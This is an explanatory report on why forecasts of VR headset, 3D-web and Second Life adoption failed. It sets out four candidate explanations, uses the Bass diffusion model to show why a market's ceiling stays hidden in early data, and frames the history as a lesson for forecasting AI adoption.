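# What the Failed Forecasts for Virtual Reality Teach About Predicting AI Adoption

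## Adoption forecasts and four reasons they fail

Virtual reality (VR) is a computer-generated scene that surrounds the user and responds to head movement, usually through a headset. For more than thirty years, people with working prototypes have predicted that large numbers of people would use VR and a three-dimensional version of the internet, but fewer people have adopted them than predicted. Companies and investors now make similar forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). They predict how many people will use chatbots, how much work firms will hand to software, and what firms will pay for it. How relevant the VR record is to those forecasts depends on why the VR forecasts failed, which people disagree about.

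Augmented reality (AR) lays computer images over the user's view of the real world. In *A Survey of Augmented Reality*, Azuma distinguished it from VR, in which the user cannot see the surrounding room. Azuma also required that AR respond in real time and fix its virtual objects in three-dimensional space, so a film with computer-generated dinosaurs does not qualify.

The metaverse, or 3D internet, is a proposed network of shared three-dimensional worlds for work, leisure and trade. Writers use the word loosely. *Definition of metaverse* (Anthopoulos, Funna and colleagues, 2023), written for the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms standards, draws on an analysis of 150 existing definitions. It defines the metaverse as "an integrative ecosystem of virtual worlds offering immersive experiences to users". This definition doesn't mention headsets, which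 matters when judging forecasts, because headsets can sell without a metaverse and people can use virtual worlds on ordinary screens.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as a model running in a loop: the model plans, calls a tool such as a search engine or a ticketing system, checks the result, updates its memory and repeats. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) distinguishes agents from conversational assistants by their ability to change other systems. For example, a chatbot can draft a refund letter, but an agent can issue the refund and edit the customer's record, so its mistakes can affect the firm's accounts.

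### What a forecast is about

A capability forecast predicts what a technology will be able to do by some date, such as a headset under $500 with no visible lag. An adoption forecast predicts how many people or firms will use the technology, how much they will use it, or what they will pay. Forecasters can get one right and the other badly wrong. The essay *Timing Technology* revisits a 1988 book in which the writer Stewart Brand recorded what researchers at MIT's Media Lab expected of the future. The researchers were remarkably accurate about what would become possible and desirable, but they, like others, misjudged the timing. In a 2013 interview that the essay quotes, Eric Jackson recalled expecting smartphones to take off in mid-2004 and being repeatedly disappointed until adoption suddenly shot up.

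The essay describes VR as an idea that was right but early. That assumes many people want VR and only the timing was wrong, which is disputed.

Reports on AI now often treat capabilities and adoption separately. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a release about an international review of AI, lists gold-medal performance on Mathematical Olympiad questions under capabilities and describes adoption as "swift, though uneven" in a separate entry.

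Which of two products has been adopted more widely depends on the measure. Suppose a headset maker ships 10 million units at $300 each, for $3 billion in revenue. Shops have sold 8 million of them, and 3 million people still use one each month, for four hours each. Suppose also that a software firm has 2 million subscribers who pay $10 a month for a design program and use it for 30 hours a month. The headset is far ahead by units and by revenue, since the design program brings in only $240 million a year. The headset's lead is smaller in active users, at 3 million to 2 million. But people spend five times as many hours on the design program, 60 million a month against 12 million.

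Shipments (units sent to shops or buyers) exceed active use (people who still use the product in a given month) whenever headsets sit in warehouses or drawers. Repeat purchases also raise sales without adding users, as when an enthusiast buys a third headset. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of adoption models, notes that sales figures combining first and repeat purchases make it hard to track how many people own the product.

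### Four explanations, and how to tell them apart

People usually give one of four explanations for a failed adoption forecast. Each implies what would happen if only the obstacle it is based on were removed, so each can be tested.

According to the compute explanation, the forecast failed because affordable hardware could not run the product well enough. If so, adoption should climb soon after good hardware reaches a price ordinary buyers will pay, even without new uses for the product or a change in who else owns one. If good, cheap hardware arrives and use stays flat, weak hardware was not the only cause.

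Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, offered an early reason to doubt the compute explanation. *Timing Technology* quotes him as saying that the obstacle to good VR "was not technical", and that someone could have built the company's Rift headset in mid-2008 for about $500. Luckey had a headset business to promote, and being able to build one headset doesn't mean a company could have mass-produced it. Even if he was right, his claim doesn't show that anyone would have bought it.

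The ergonomic explanation attributes the failure to headsets that were uncomfortable, sickening or tiresome to use. If it is right, lighter, steadier headsets should first lengthen sessions among existing owners and bring back some who gave up, then increase sales to newcomers. A rise in sales without a rise in hours per owner would suggest another cause, such as a lower price.

Comfort alone may not increase VR use much. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) asked computer users how useful and how easy to use they found their software, and compared the answers with how much they used it or expected to use it. Ease of use correlated with current use at 0.45 in one study and with expected future use at 0.59 in the other, but perceived usefulness correlated significantly more strongly in both. Davis also suspected that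 ease of use works partly by making a program seem more useful. Wearing a headset demands more of people than learning a menu, so these results may understate the role of discomfort in VR. They still suggest that comfort increases use mainly when people have a reason to put the headset on.

Under the network-effect explanation, a product fails because it is worth little until other people use it or build for it. Suppose a company tries to fix this by paying developers to write software, giving the product away, or connecting it to an existing audience. If missing users and software were the obstacle, growth should continue after the subsidy stops, because each new user makes the product more attractive to the next. If people leave when the subsidy stops, they were there only because of it.

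The Dvorak keyboard shows how an obstacle of this sort can outlast a technical one. Langrené and colleagues retell the story from *Diffusion of Innovations*, the 1962 book by the sociologist Everett Rogers. The makers of early typewriters arranged the QWERTY keys to slow typists down and so prevent jams. August Dvorak designed a more convenient layout in 1932, though how much better it is remains disputed. Computers later eliminated jams, but by then typists, teachers and manufacturers had all settled on QWERTY, and Dvorak's layout still did not spread.

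The remaining explanation is weak demand, meaning that too few people wanted what the product did, even when it worked. Improving the device does not solve this problem. It goes away only when someone finds a use that many people want. Adoption should then rise even if the hardware is clumsy, because people put up with a lot for something they want. If nobody finds such a use, people will try the product and stop, even if it becomes cheap, comfortable and well supplied with software.

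It is easy to settle on the demand explanation too early. The videophone appeared at the 1964 New York World's Fair and failed to displace the telephone. Commentators concluded that people did not want to be seen during a call, or to put on make-up to answer the phone. *Timing Technology* recounts that by 2012 an aunt was chatting with her daughter by video on an iPhone, and concludes that the old machines "simply weren't good enough". The case counts strongly against the demand explanation. It supports the compute explanation less than the essay suggests, because the iPhone improved the hardware and put it in millions of people's pockets at the same time. The videophone's lack of users may have mattered as much as its poor pictures.

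Several obstacles can also limit adoption at once. If a headset is both too weak and too heavy, a faster chip alone may change nothing, even if the weak chip was part of the problem. When adoption does not rise after one obstacle is removed, that shows only that the obstacle did not cause the failure by itself. A rise is more informative, provided nothing else changed in the same years. The most useful evidence comes from a series of cases in which different obstacles were removed at different times.

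### The Bass model

Demand is also the hardest of the four to judge from early sales, and the standard mathematical model of adoption shows why. In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, Frank Bass (1969) assumed that when a person first buys a product depends on how many others have already bought it. Bass tested the model on past sales of eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the size and date of the sales peak well. He then made a long-range forecast for color television.

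The model has three fixed quantities. The market ceiling, m, is the largest number of users the product will ever reach. The coefficient p measures adoption that happens independently of other users, and q measures imitation. If N is the number of users so far, then a person who has not yet adopted does so at the rate p + qN/m, as the teaching note *The Bass Model* sets out. Multiply that by the m − N people who remain, and the rate of new adoption is

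dN/dt = (p + qN/m)(m − N).

Multiplying out the brackets gives

dN/dt = pm + (q − p)N − (q/m)N².

Early on, N is tiny compared with m, so the last term is close to zero and the first two determine nearly all of the adoption rate. The product pm sets how many people adopt in the opening months, and the difference q − p sets how fast the number then grows. Outside the product pm, the ceiling m appears only in the last term, so two products with the same pm and the same q − p look almost identical at the start, however different their ceilings.

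Suppose one product has a ceiling of m = 50 million users, with p = 0.02 and q = 0.40. Another has a ceiling of m = 500 million, with p = 0.002 and q = 0.382. Both have pm = 1 million a year and q − p = 0.38.

| Years after launch | Users, ceiling of 50 million | Users, ceiling of 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| 2 | 2.9 million | 3.0 million |
| 3 | 5.4 million | 5.6 million |
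| 5 | 12.7 million | 14.7 million |
| 10 | 38 million | 96 million |

After three years, the two products' user counts differ by about 4 percent. Yearly adoption differs more, at 2.8 million against 3.1 million, but a price cut or strong Christmas sales could hide that. By the tenth year, one product has two and a half times as many users as the 50-million product, and its yearly adoption is still rising. That adoption peaks in the fourteenth year, compared with the eighth for the 50-million product.

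An investor who sees 5.5 million users and fast growth in year three cannot tell from those figures whether the product will satisfy a niche or a mass market. In its simplest form, the demand explanation is that the potential market, m, is small, and a product with a small market can still have a boom.

### How long the ceiling stays hidden

A formula from *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?* (2019) shows how sensitive early estimates are to the measured growth rate. For a product that spreads by imitation alone, the ceiling on users equals N × q/(q − r), where N is the current number of users, q is the strength of imitation and r is the current growth rate. With 5 million users and q = 0.40, the ceiling is 50 million if users are growing at 36 percent a year and 200 million if they are growing at 39 percent. Sales figures for a young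 product are rarely accurate enough to distinguish those two rates.

Baek, Farias and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model*, worked out how much data a forecaster needs to estimate the equation's parameters. If adoption followed the equation exactly, any short stretch of the curve would be enough to recover them all. But real adoption is noisy, and they proved that no unbiased estimate of the ceiling can then be accurate until the number of adopters passes roughly m to the power of two-thirds. For products that spread almost wholly by imitation, this happens at least two-thirds of the way to the sales peak. The imitation rate is always easier to learn than the ceiling, and so is pm unless independent adoption is negligible.

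The two-thirds rule does not fit products that a fair number of people buy unprompted. For these, the threshold comes much sooner. In the worked example, it is the two-thirds power of 50 million, or about 136,000 users, which the product would pass in its second month. But this bound is a minimum, because it assumes an exact count of adopters, a market that follows the equation exactly, and a forecaster who already knows q and pm, none of which headset makers and analysts have had.

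The problem lasts longer with real data. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) refitted the Bass model to twelve innovations as more years of data became available. On average, each 10 percent increase in the number of adopters came with an increase of about 5 percent in the estimated ceiling. The estimate was often close to the latest total, and in simulations of realistic markets it could be 20 percent below the true ceiling. Adding parameters to the model made the drift worse.

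Curve-fitting errors tend to put the ceiling too low, but the VR forecasts put it too high, so curve-fitting is unlikely to explain their failure. Their ceilings must have come from outside the sales data, as ceilings in early forecasts nearly always do.

### What a forecaster can use instead

The usual outside source is a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the current one. This can work well, as Baek and colleagues showed early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They estimated the ceiling on infections in regions that had already peaked, then applied those ceilings to similar regions that had not. When the target date was far off, their forecasts clearly beat those fitted to each region's own data. But every region faced the same virus. A forecaster who models headsets on smartphones and tablets, as Goldman Sachs did in 2016, assumes a very large m before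 seeing any sales. Several years of early sales may do nothing to correct that assumption, so the choice of reference class largely settles the forecast.

*Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) found that, among consumer durables, a longer gap between a product's development and its launch went with a lower p and a later sales peak. Adding that gap to the model significantly improved early forecasts, though it helps more with timing than with size.

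Repeat use is the best thing to measure early, because it bears directly on demand and can be measured without knowing m. Fourt and Woodlock forecast first and repeat purchases of new groceries separately in a 1960 paper that Bass cited. In the basic Bass equation nobody quits, but Langrené and colleagues describe a version that subtracts μN, where μ is the yearly rate at which users quit. For the 50-million product above, the number of users levels off at about 27 million if μ = 0.2 and about 6 million if μ = 0.5, though the same 50 million people remain willing to try it.

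A forecaster can estimate μ within a year of launch by counting how many of one month's buyers still use the product six and twelve months later. Hours per active user and the share who pay full price once discounts end are nearly as quick to collect.

The main weakness of early retention figures is that the first buyers are usually the keenest, so good retention among them may not carry over to later buyers. Poor retention is much stronger evidence, because a product that enthusiasts abandon within months is unlikely to keep other users unless it changes.

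## Virtual reality in the 1990s: arcades, consoles and the 3D web

Ivan Sutherland, a pioneer of computer graphics, demonstrated a head-mounted display in 1968, but such displays stayed in laboratories for most of the next two decades. Jaron Lanier founded VPL Research in 1984 with the profits from a video game. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, describes VPL as the first commercial VR company. VPL sold goggles and the DataGlove, which let a computer track the wearer's hand. Fiber-optic cables ran along the glove's fingers, and bending a finger changed how much light came through.

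NASA gave Lanier a contract to build the glove. *Overall Assessment*, a survey of the field from the early 1990s, put its price at about $10,000. The Power Glove, a cheap version for Nintendo's games console, failed. The council took this failure as a sign that the 1980s were too early for industry to develop VR without public money, which is also what it wrote its history to argue. VPL went bankrupt, and Sun Microsystems bought its patents in 1998.

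Virtuality, a British company that Jonathan Waldern founded in 1987, put VR in arcades, where players could try it without buying any equipment. It launched its first machine in London in 1990 and an arcade version in 1991. The player stood inside a waist-high ring, wearing a headset and holding a joystick, and could fight other players on linked machines. Virtuality also sold systems to British Telecom, Ford and IBM. Arcade VR machines could cost well over $10,000, so few sites had them. Virtuality released a sharper, lighter headset in 1994, but players were leaving arcades for home consoles, and the company went bankrupt in 1997. By then about 1,200 of its arcade machines were in use.

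Sega announced a VR headset for its Genesis home console in 1991 and showed it to journalists and retailers in 1993. The Video Game History Foundation's *Sega VR Revived*, which reconstructs the device from the source code of one of its games, puts the target price at $200. Sega could aim that low because it had licensed a head tracker that cost about $1 to make. The headset disappeared from release schedules in 1994. Sega officially said the experience was so realistic that players might hurt themselves moving around. But the Stanford Research Institute had warned the company of headaches, dizziness and sickness, particularly in children, and Tom Kalinske, who ran Sega of America, later confirmed that these were major factors.

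Nintendo released the Virtual Boy in Japan in July 1995 and in the United States a month later, for $179.99. Players leaned into an eyepiece on a stand and saw red images on a black background, with a slightly different view for each eye to create depth. Nintendo sold 770,000 units and withdrew the console in Japan after five months and in North America the next year. Only 22 games came out for it. The Virtual Boy did not track the player's head, so despite its name it was not VR as this report defines it.

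### What people expected

Asked around 1991 how large the VR market would be in twenty years, Bill Bricken, chief scientist at a VR laboratory at the University of Washington, answered, "Just the Gross National Product." *Markets and Application Areas* records the remark and dismisses it as hype meant to raise funds. It still suggests that VR could take a substantial share of the computer market within a decade, though companies on the US West Coast admitted that they had almost no domestic sales. Twenty years later, there was hardly any consumer market. According to Quartz, consumer VR was largely dormant from the late 1990s until the Oculus Rift's fundraising campaign in 2012.

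*Overall Assessment* more modestly forecast that within a few years every computer would offer VR as an add-on, much as personal computers had acquired the mouse. It expected consumer systems to cost about $100 by the mid-1990s. It based this on the falling price of a VR peripheral, from $1 million in the 1970s to $100,000 in the 1980s and $10,000 in the early 1990s. At that rate, a tenfold drop each decade, the price would have reached about $1,000 around 2000, so a $100 system by the mid-1990s required prices to fall far faster than they ever had.

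Headset prices fell faster than the trend. By the mid-1990s, a personal computer owner could buy a headset with head tracking for between $800 and $1,000. One of these, the VFX1, worked with popular games including *Doom* and *Descent*. None of these headsets became a standard accessory.

In April 1993, James Dailey, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel studying at the National Defense University, forecast both the capability and the adoption of VR. In *Virtual Reality* (Dailey, 1993), he predicted that usable VR products would reach the home within five years, while the VR of science fiction was still about twenty years away. He also wrote that the potential effect on everyday life would "far exceed the telephone and television - combined."

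The first part was roughly right. Households could buy headsets well before 1998, and that August the electronics company Philips released another, based on Virtuality's technology. Philips and the Japanese toy maker Takara, which also used Virtuality's technology, together sold more than 160,000 headsets. But nothing suggests that these products changed many people's lives.

### Why a late picture makes people sick

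The compute explanation is plausible for headsets because they need more computing power than an ordinary screen does. Whenever the wearer's head moves, a tracker measures where it is pointing, and the computer works out what each eye should see, draws both views, and sends them to the screens. The delay between moving the head and seeing the updated picture is called lag.

Dailey reported that good systems in 1993 took 60 to 70 milliseconds to draw and display a scene, while their trackers took another 100 to 200. If the two delays simply add, the total is 160 to 270 milliseconds. People can notice a delay of about 10 milliseconds.

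If a headset has a lag of 200 milliseconds and the wearer turns their head at 100 degrees a second, an unhurried glance, the head turns another 20 degrees before the screen shows a given view. The virtual room seems to drag along with the wearer, then slides back into place after the head stops. The inner ear senses the turn almost at once, but the eyes see a different movement, and this conflict is a main cause of headset sickness.

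The error grows as the head moves faster, so people could reduce it by moving slowly. Electric Eggplant's *Virtual Reality* describes a 1989 demonstration in which the visitor moved slowly and steadied the helmet with one hand. The visitor still felt slightly sick but was delighted to spend half an hour there.

People can partly adapt to a constant lag, though they have to readjust when they take the headset off. A lag that keeps changing is worse. Computers build virtual scenes from flat shapes called polygons, and the more polygons are in view, the longer each picture takes to draw. A crowded room could therefore lag more than an empty one, so designers had to choose between detail and responsiveness.

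Virtuality's first machines could draw about 30,000 polygons a second for each eye, at 20 frames a second. Each frame therefore had about 1,500 polygons to cover the floor, the walls and every opponent. Each eye's screen had 372 by 250 pixels.

The Sega game was slower still, at 15 pictures a second, so each picture stayed on screen for 67 milliseconds. The Video Game History Foundation found that the headset could run at 60 updates a second, which means the limit came from the console or the game. A faster console would not have fixed the tracker, which followed the head turning left and right and nodding up and down but ignored sideways tilt. A player who tilted their head sideways would have seen the horizon tilt too.

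Dailey wrote that a lag of 300 milliseconds would cause motion sickness. Smaller delays were probably enough to cause it. In an interview that Unseen64 reproduces, Kevin McGrath, who programmed the Sega game, worried about nausea if the graphics were "just slightly out of sync" with the player's head.

The pictures were also blurred. The CyberMaxx, an $889 headset, spread 320 pixels across 58 degrees of view, or between five and six pixels per degree. A person with normal eyesight can resolve about 60. Wearing the headset therefore made vision about ten times worse than normal, which is roughly the threshold for legal blindness in the United States. A rival headset, the i-glasses, had a sharper picture because it put 640 pixels across a much narrower view.

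### How far weak hardware explains the failures

The compute explanation fits Sega's headset best. The console drew images slowly, which can cause nausea, and the nausea contributed to the cancellation. The ergonomic explanation also applies, since Sega worried about players' discomfort, but much of that discomfort came from weak hardware. The cancellation is not evidence about demand, because the headset never went on sale.

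Virtuality's case is less clear. Arcades let people try VR for the price of a game, yet there was never enough demand for more than a modest number of machines. Better graphics in 1994 did not save the company, which is slight evidence against the view that VR failed for lack of computing power. But the new machines were still far from realistic, and the arcade business was in decline.

Display lag cannot explain the Virtual Boy's failure, because the picture did not respond to the player's head movements. The hardware was nonetheless poor. A color display with head tracking might have sold better, but Nintendo could hardly have offered one for $180 in 1995.

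The Virtual Reality Modeling Language (VRML) needed no headset, so it allows a separate test. Dave Raggett, a web engineer, proposed a language for three-dimensional web pages in 1994, and developers completed the first specification that November. A VRML file lists the corners, surfaces and colors of objects as text. A browser plug-in turned the list into a scene that a user could move through on an ordinary screen.

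Silicon Graphics, which made graphics workstations, promoted VRML through a software division. VRML became an international standard in 1997, and Sony installed a VRML program on its Vaio computers from that year until 2001. Yet VRML was never widely used. Silicon Graphics sold the division in 1998, and the company that ended up with the software did not distribute it.

Slow connections may have limited the use of VRML, a file format for 3D scenes on the web. Most people reached the web by telephone, and a common 28.8-kilobit-per-second modem took about 28 seconds to download a 100-kilobyte file. But a VRML file describes shapes instead of storing a picture of them, so a simple scene could be smaller than the photographs web users were already waiting for. Realistic surfaces and sound made the files bigger. Many home computers also had no 3D graphics hardware, so movement through a detailed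 scene was jerky.

The writer Clay Shirky offered a different diagnosis in March 1998, calling VRML a "technology in search of a problem." He contrasted it with *Quake*, a popular 3D shooting game that ran on ordinary home computers. Shirky argued that *Quake*'s makers knew what it was for, so they knew when to give up detail for speed. He thought VRML ran badly partly because its designers, who were trying to support every possible use, had no basis for such choices.

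Slow connections may still have held VRML back, because *Quake* players already had the game's scenery on their own computers. Online, the game mainly had to send the players' movements. A VRML user had to download each new place before entering it.

Faster connections and graphics chips reached most households in the 2000s, but 3D web products from Microsoft and Adobe still disappeared. Browsers can now draw 3D scenes without a plug-in, and websites use this for games and to let shoppers rotate products, but most other pages are still flat. People can find a train time or a news story faster by scanning text or typing a search than by walking through a virtual building.

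Habit may also have played a part, since designers and users had settled on flat pages by the time fast connections arrived, much as typists had settled on QWERTY. But web pages have since added video and maps, so habit alone probably didn't keep 3D out. Slow computers may well explain why VRML failed in the 1990s, but weak demand is a better explanation for why nothing replaced it. VRML did remain in use as a format for exchanging 3D models between design programs, whose users already work in three dimensions.

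### Waiting for faster chips

Experts at the time knew that VR did not yet work properly. The National Research Council's *Virtual Reality* (1995) described the field as having an "extremely high 'talk-to-work'" ratio. In April 1998 Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, judged that VR "almost works". He listed faults including images that swam because of lag and a resolution that left the user "legally blind". Others doubted its purpose. Sutton (2014), in *We were promised jetpacks!*, recalls a 1999 article in *The Psychologist* that noted people had called VR "a solution looking for a problem", although the article argued that psychologists had good uses for it.

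Ben Delaney, a market analyst who had covered VR since 1991, thought that only the media hype had died. In *What Became of Virtual Reality?*, Delaney (2000) valued the industry at $24 billion that year and expected more than $37 billion in 2001. The figures came from his own firm, CyberEdge, and covered everything from simple 3D chat rooms to military simulators. According to Flight International, CyberEdge had earlier forecast a market of nearly $1 billion for 1998. Much of the apparent growth may therefore reflect a broader definition of the market.

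The number of systems sold gives a better idea of the size of the business. Delaney counted just over 9,000 sold in 2000 at an average price of about $140,000, for a total of roughly $1.3 billion, or about 5 percent of the $24 billion. Buyers used the systems for research, product design and medical training, and rated them 2.95 out of 5.

In 2000 it was reasonable to expect that faster chips would change this. Firms were paying $140,000 for systems they did not much like, so a better system at a hundredth of the price could plausibly find many more buyers. The faults on Brooks's list were mostly engineering problems, and the hardware was improving at a fairly predictable rate. Dailey had estimated that a realistic scene needed 100 million polygons a second per eye, when the best systems managed about 200,000 with surface texture. Closing that 500-fold gap would take about nine doublings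 of computing power. At one doubling every eighteen months to two years, that would happen between about 2006 and 2011. By 1997 a research machine at Brooks's university could draw about 45 million textured polygons a second.

The National Research Council had reached a similar view in 1995. According to a summary on the VR history site VRtifacts, the council expected the commercial market to supply the computers but thought the government should step in on software. It recommended a major program that would include research on how people find their way around virtual worlds.

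There was good support for "wait for faster chips" as a forecast of what VR would be able to do, but predicting adoption also meant assuming that households would want VR once it worked, and there was little evidence for that. Professional buyers had a job that VR helped them do. Families had been offered only a few poor products, so their indifference did not show whether they would want a good one.

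Delaney later put more weight on this problem. In MIXED's *Virtual-Reality-Industrie*, an interview from shortly before the first consumer Oculus headset went on sale, Delaney said that cost was becoming less of an issue by the mid-to-late 1990s and that the main trouble was bad content. Delaney doubted that VR would be a large success with consumers ("No one is clamoring for it") but still expected it to matter in professional work.

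## Gartner's 2007 forecast for virtual worlds

A virtual world is a simulated place that many people share online, each moving through it as a figure called an avatar. By 2007 many households had the fast connections and graphics chips that VRML's users had lacked, so they could enter a virtual world from an ordinary computer, without a headset. That April Gartner, a technology advisory firm, forecast that 80 percent of active internet users and 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies would have a "second life" in a virtual world by the end of 2011.

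The phrase alluded to Second Life, the best known of these worlds, which the San Francisco company Linden Lab opened to the public in 2003. Its users build nearly everything in it and sell their work to each other for Linden dollars, which they can exchange for US dollars. According to UgoTrade's *Developing Worlds, Virtual and Real* (2007), Gartner added that people's second lives would be "not necessarily IN" Second Life.

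### The evidence behind the number

Gartner's advice to firms was far more cautious than its headline forecast. Steve Prentice, the Gartner analyst who presented the forecast, told firms to run small experiments, support employees who were already enthusiasts, and look for community benefits instead of sales. iTnews' *Most web users to have 'second life' by 2011* reported his warning that most virtual worlds would bring firms no profit for three years. Writers Write's *Gartner Says 50 Million in Virtual Worlds by 2011* (2007) reproduced five "laws" that Gartner published for companies, along with the criticism that corporate showrooms in Second Life were usually empty.

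Gartner offered little support for its 80 percent figure. Prentice even said growth in virtual worlds was "significant but lower than it appears", and that non-game worlds had few users compared with large online games. Locock (2007) complained in *Second Life is rubbish* that nothing in the press release justified its headline, and suggested Gartner might have guessed. When UgoTrade raised the critics' doubts, Prentice replied that things always happen sooner than people think, though the VR forecasts of the early 1990s are a clear counterexample.

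Others soon cited Gartner's number as evidence. *A Second Life for organizations?*, a management paper, gave it as a reason for executives to learn about virtual worlds. The paper dropped the word "active", which extended the claim to all internet users. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, and Elon University asked experts about a scenario for 2020 in which most well-equipped internet users would spend some of their waking hours in artificial or augmented worlds. According to Elon University's *The 2008 Survey*, 55 percent of the 578 experts mostly agreed and 30 percent mostly disagreed. But the organizers had shown them Gartner's forecast first, so their agreement is not independent support for it. Pew also cautioned that the sample was not random and that the scenario was meant to provoke responses and was not a formal forecast.

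At about the same time, the research firm eMarketer made a narrower prediction that more than half of the children who used the internet would regularly visit virtual worlds by 2012, as Adweek's *eMarketer* reported. This forecast at least had a baseline, since 6 million children aged 3 to 11, or 37 percent of those online, already visited one at least once a month. Pew's surveys of the period started at age 12, so they cannot show whether the forecast came true.

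In May 2008, Gartner found that nine in ten corporate projects in virtual worlds failed within 18 months. It blamed firms for focusing on the technology instead of on what users wanted, according to Silicon Republic's *Corporate virtual worlds implode at hyper speed* (2008). In the same study, Gartner still forecast that 70 percent of all organizations would be using virtual worlds by 2012, because it expected them to learn from these failures, according to Engadget's *Study says 90% of virtual worlds don't last 18 months* (2008).

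### How many people used Second Life

Reporters usually measured Second Life by its number of "residents", which meant registered accounts. That total almost never fell, because people who gave up rarely closed their accounts. In *Second Life hard numbers*, Koster, a game designer, noted that only about 1.9 million people had logged in to the 3.1 million accounts registered by January 2007. A Linden Lab executive told Koster that more than half of the other 1.2 million accounts belonged to people who never managed to log in, for reasons such as a weak computer or a confusing interface, and that the rest were second accounts.

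Clay Shirky, who had dismissed VRML in 1998, estimated how many people returned to Second Life by taking the accounts that had logged in during the previous 30 days and subtracting those logging in for the first time. That left 135,899 for January 2007, although about 1.42 million people had tried Second Life during 2006, as Shirky told Fox News in *'Second Life' User Numbers Don't Quite Add Up*. A similar calculation by Locock that August gave only 5,552 returning users, which is far too low because Locock subtracted new registrations, many of which never led to a log-in.

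Comscore (2007), which tracks a panel of internet users, estimated that 1.28 million people logged in during March 2007, 46 percent more than in January. Only 207,000 of them were in the United States. The worldwide figure then barely changed for six years, while registrations kept climbing:

| Date | Registered accounts | Active users | Test for "active" |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | 9.2 million | 0.98 million | Logged in within 30 days |
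| December 2007 | 11.7 million | 1.27 million | Over an hour in 60 days |
| Mid-2011 | 27 million | About 1 million | Logged in that month |
| June 2013 | Nearly 36 million | 1 million | Active that month |

The first row is from Locock, and the second is from Engadget's *Yesterday in Second Life, Sunday 30 December, 2007* (2007). For 2011, the registrations are from Hypergrid Business' *Virtual world usage accelerates* (2011), and the log-ins are from a Slate article quoted in ArtsJournal's *Second Life Was Hot. So Why Did It Fail?* The last row is from Linden Lab's *Second Life Celebrates 10-Year Anniversary* (2013). In 2012, the first full year after the forecast's deadline, the number of people online at once was stable, but the number of land regions fell from about 31,000 to 28,300, according to Shuftan (2012).

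A Bass curve fitted to registrations would have shown a market that tripled between 2007 and 2013, but active use had almost stopped growing. Engadget's *Is Linden Lab wasting its time on the existing Second Life* (2009) reported that Second Life was still gaining more than 9,000 accounts a day in late 2009, which is about 3.3 million a year. If a tenth of those newcomers stayed, about 330,000 established users must have been leaving each year, since the number of active users was flat.

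The one-in-ten figure came from Linden Lab. Engadget's *Key Second Life metrics for October and November* (2007) reported that about 10 percent of new users remained after 90 days, and that this had hardly changed in a year. Retention was therefore already low before Gartner's forecast, and such low retention among early users was a strong warning.

The people who kept using Second Life valued it. Active users averaged about 45 hours there in November 2007. In the second quarter of 2011, users traded $30.6 million worth of Linden dollars on the company's currency exchange, according to Linden Lab's *The Second Life Economy in Q2 2011*. Modem World's *You proceed from a false assumption* (2012) argued that the failure of Second Life was a myth that journalists repeated without checking. That is fair as a description of the business, since a million regular users is a respectable niche, but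 it is far short of the 80 percent of internet users in Gartner's forecast.

### Why most people left

Second Life ran on a flat screen, so heavy headsets and motion sickness cannot explain why most newcomers gave up. Weak computers and a difficult interface were part of the reason, since they had kept out several hundred thousand people by January 2007. But use showed no lasting rise over the next six years, even as home computers improved.

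Linden Lab also made Second Life easier to join. In spring 2011 it introduced a simpler version of the program and a smoother sign-up process. Daily registrations rose by 28 percent from the previous quarter, while monthly users rose by 2.8 percent. Creative Shed's *First quarter 2011 results for Second Life* had put sign-ups at about 10,000 a day, so the change brought in roughly 80,000 extra accounts a month. Monthly users grew by about 28,000 from a base of a million, and those extra users could all have been newcomers on their first visit. These figures cover only one quarter, but they don't show that easier entry made people stay.

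A lack of users is a more plausible obstacle. A virtual world is dull when nobody is around, and Second Life's users were thinly spread. Its record was 88,199 people online at once, in March 2009, according to Engadget's *Second Life user-concurrency spends year in slow decline* (2009). Spread evenly over the 28,300 regions that remained in late 2012, that many people would have come to about three per region.

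Second Life's registrations nearly quadrupled during 2007, but newcomers were no more likely to stay. If emptiness had been the main problem, retention should have improved as the population grew. Companies had also moved in, giving Second Life publicity and free things to visit. This subsidy attracted visitors but did not start the self-sustaining growth that the network-effect explanation predicts.

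Over the same years, Facebook grew from 20 million monthly users in April 2007 to 845 million at the end of 2011, according to company figures listed by Associated Press (2012). Facebook's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012) reported that 483 million people used it on an average day in December 2011, or 57 percent of the monthly total. Facebook was also of little use to a person whose friends were not on it, but it asked people to use their real names and connect with people they already knew, so a handful of friends was enough to make it useful. People who entered Second Life under invented names, by contrast, met mostly strangers.

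This supports the demand explanation. Hundreds of millions of people wanted to spend time with others online, but few wanted to do it through an avatar in a 3D landscape when they could read a friend's news on a page in seconds. Dan and Chip Heath made a related argument in Slate, summarized in *Got a Tech Hunch?* (Cantor, 2011). They suggested asking what job customers would "hire" a product to do, as commuters hire a milkshake for an easy breakfast, and Second Life had no obvious job for most people. But Facebook's growth probably made Second Life less attractive by giving people's friends somewhere else to gather, so network effects may have widened a gap that weak demand opened.

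### Games on flat screens

The best defense of Gartner's forecast is that huge audiences did later enter shared 3D worlds. According to Roblox (2012), its platform, where players make games for one another, had over 20 million accounts and 7 million monthly visitors in December 2011, the month of Gartner's deadline. Minecraft, in which players build with blocks, had 10 million accounts in June 2011. Roblox, Minecraft and the shooting game Fortnite each went on to draw tens of millions of players a month, mostly on phones, consoles and computers. On this view, Gartner correctly predicted where people were going but got the date wrong, as some forecasters did with smartphones.

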